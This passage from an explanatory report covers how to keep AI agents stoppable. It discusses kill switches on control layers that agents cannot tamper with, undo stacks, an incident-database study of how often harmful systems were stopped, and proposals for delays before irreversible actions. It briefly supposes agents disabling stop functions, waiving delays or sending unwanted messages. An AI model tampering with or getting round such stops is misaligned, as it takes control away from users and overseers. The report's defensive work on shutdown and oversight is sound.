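Bengio and colleagues also collect guidance that would help keep stop buttons working in consumer products. A case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which applies the country's framework for agents to OpenClaw, recommends running kill switches on a separate control layer that the agent cannot tamper with. Huawei's security policy for its HarmonyOS operating system forbids agents to disable the "back" key or the functions that end a process, because doing so could trap a user.

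Letting users reverse an agent's actions is harder than giving them a stop button. Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which group actions so that someone can reverse them together. For the inbox agent, an undo stack could return forty newsletters to the inbox in one step, but it could not unsend a reply.

The companion report leaves the permanent retirement of agents to future work. It lists revoking credentials, ending helper agents and background tasks, and preserving evidence among the problems to study. A thorough hard stop also requires several of these steps, so the Consensus doesn't yet give users a complete shutdown procedure.

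### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harms and near harms involving AI. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code 1,400 incidents according to fixed instructions, recording what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. *The Law of Stop* reports that there was no stop in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%.

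Many of the harms ended before anyone could react, so the 972 of 1,213 cases counted as "no stop" were not all failed attempts to stop a system. In one case, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study counts this case as "no stop" because the harm was already complete.

Companies, courts or public agencies decided most of the 241 system stops. Automatic technical cutoffs accounted for only 32. Perez concludes that legal authority was the missing element in 506 of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but absent.

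By contrast, stops were more common with agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems, including self-driving cars, that pursue an objective over several steps and act with limited supervision. Of the 120 incidents involving agentic systems, 32% included a stop, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. In 35 agentic cases, a stop was possible but absent. The missing element was technical in 30 of these and legal in five.

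But only six of those 30 cases involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles, eight involved robots and one involved another kind of system. Vehicles and inbox agents may also have different shortcomings. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. Preventing that crash required better hazard detection, whereas Khan has already built a gate that can hold an e-mail.

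Perez's figures also imply that unused stops were more common than missing ones. A stop was used in 38 of the 120 agentic incidents and absent in 35, which leaves 47 in which one was available but nobody used it. The exact split is uncertain, because the models' labels often differed on whether a stop was available or merely possible, and Perez's tie-breaking rule favoured "available but not used". Even so, requiring companies to build a stop button would not have been enough in many of these cases.

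### How far to trust the machine coding

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but this sounds better than it is. Most incidents had no stop, so two coders could often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models agreed 80% of the time on this question, with a κ of 0.46. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 63%, so the models achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. On whether a stop was feasible, they agreed in only 60% of incidents, with a κ of 0.32.

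The finding that most incidents had no stop holds up fairly well despite these disagreements. Resolving the contested cases the other way raises the share with no stop from 80% to about 86%, and the share is 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. Both models can make the same mistake, however. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. He deliberately chose harder and higher-stakes cases, so this is not an error rate for the whole study.

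The explanations of what was missing are less certain. The models had instructions to code deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, which partly explains the large share of legal gaps. The result for agentic systems depends on the study's ratings of each system's autonomy, which were among its least reliable judgments. Perez settled the contested ratings himself and did not plan this breakdown in advance.

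The database relies on public reports, so it misses incidents that nobody reported, and better coding could not correct for that. Someone who stops an agent after it wrongly archives two newsletters, for example, has little reason to tell a journalist. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that publicly reported harms often continue to the end without being stopped, but it can't be used to estimate how often users manage to stop their own agents.

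### Delaying irreversible actions

Besides stops, Perez's *The Law of Stop* proposes that, for certain actions, the law require a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, a mail service could wait before sending a message, and deleted files could remain recoverable. The delay would apply only where the potential harm justified it, with exceptions for cases where waiting would be dangerous.

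A delay before sending could help even a slow user. Suppose an agent sends one unwanted message every second and its user takes 88 seconds to stop it. If the mail service held each message for two minutes and allowed cancellation, the user could still cancel all of them. The delay would do little for someone who was asleep for eight hours, and the service would have to keep the agent from waiving it.

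Perez wants equipment that an agent physically controls to have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge. He also proposes giving people the right to keep copies of essential medical and financial records where the agent can't access them. Existing US rules give patients access to their health records but don't require anyone to keep such a copy.
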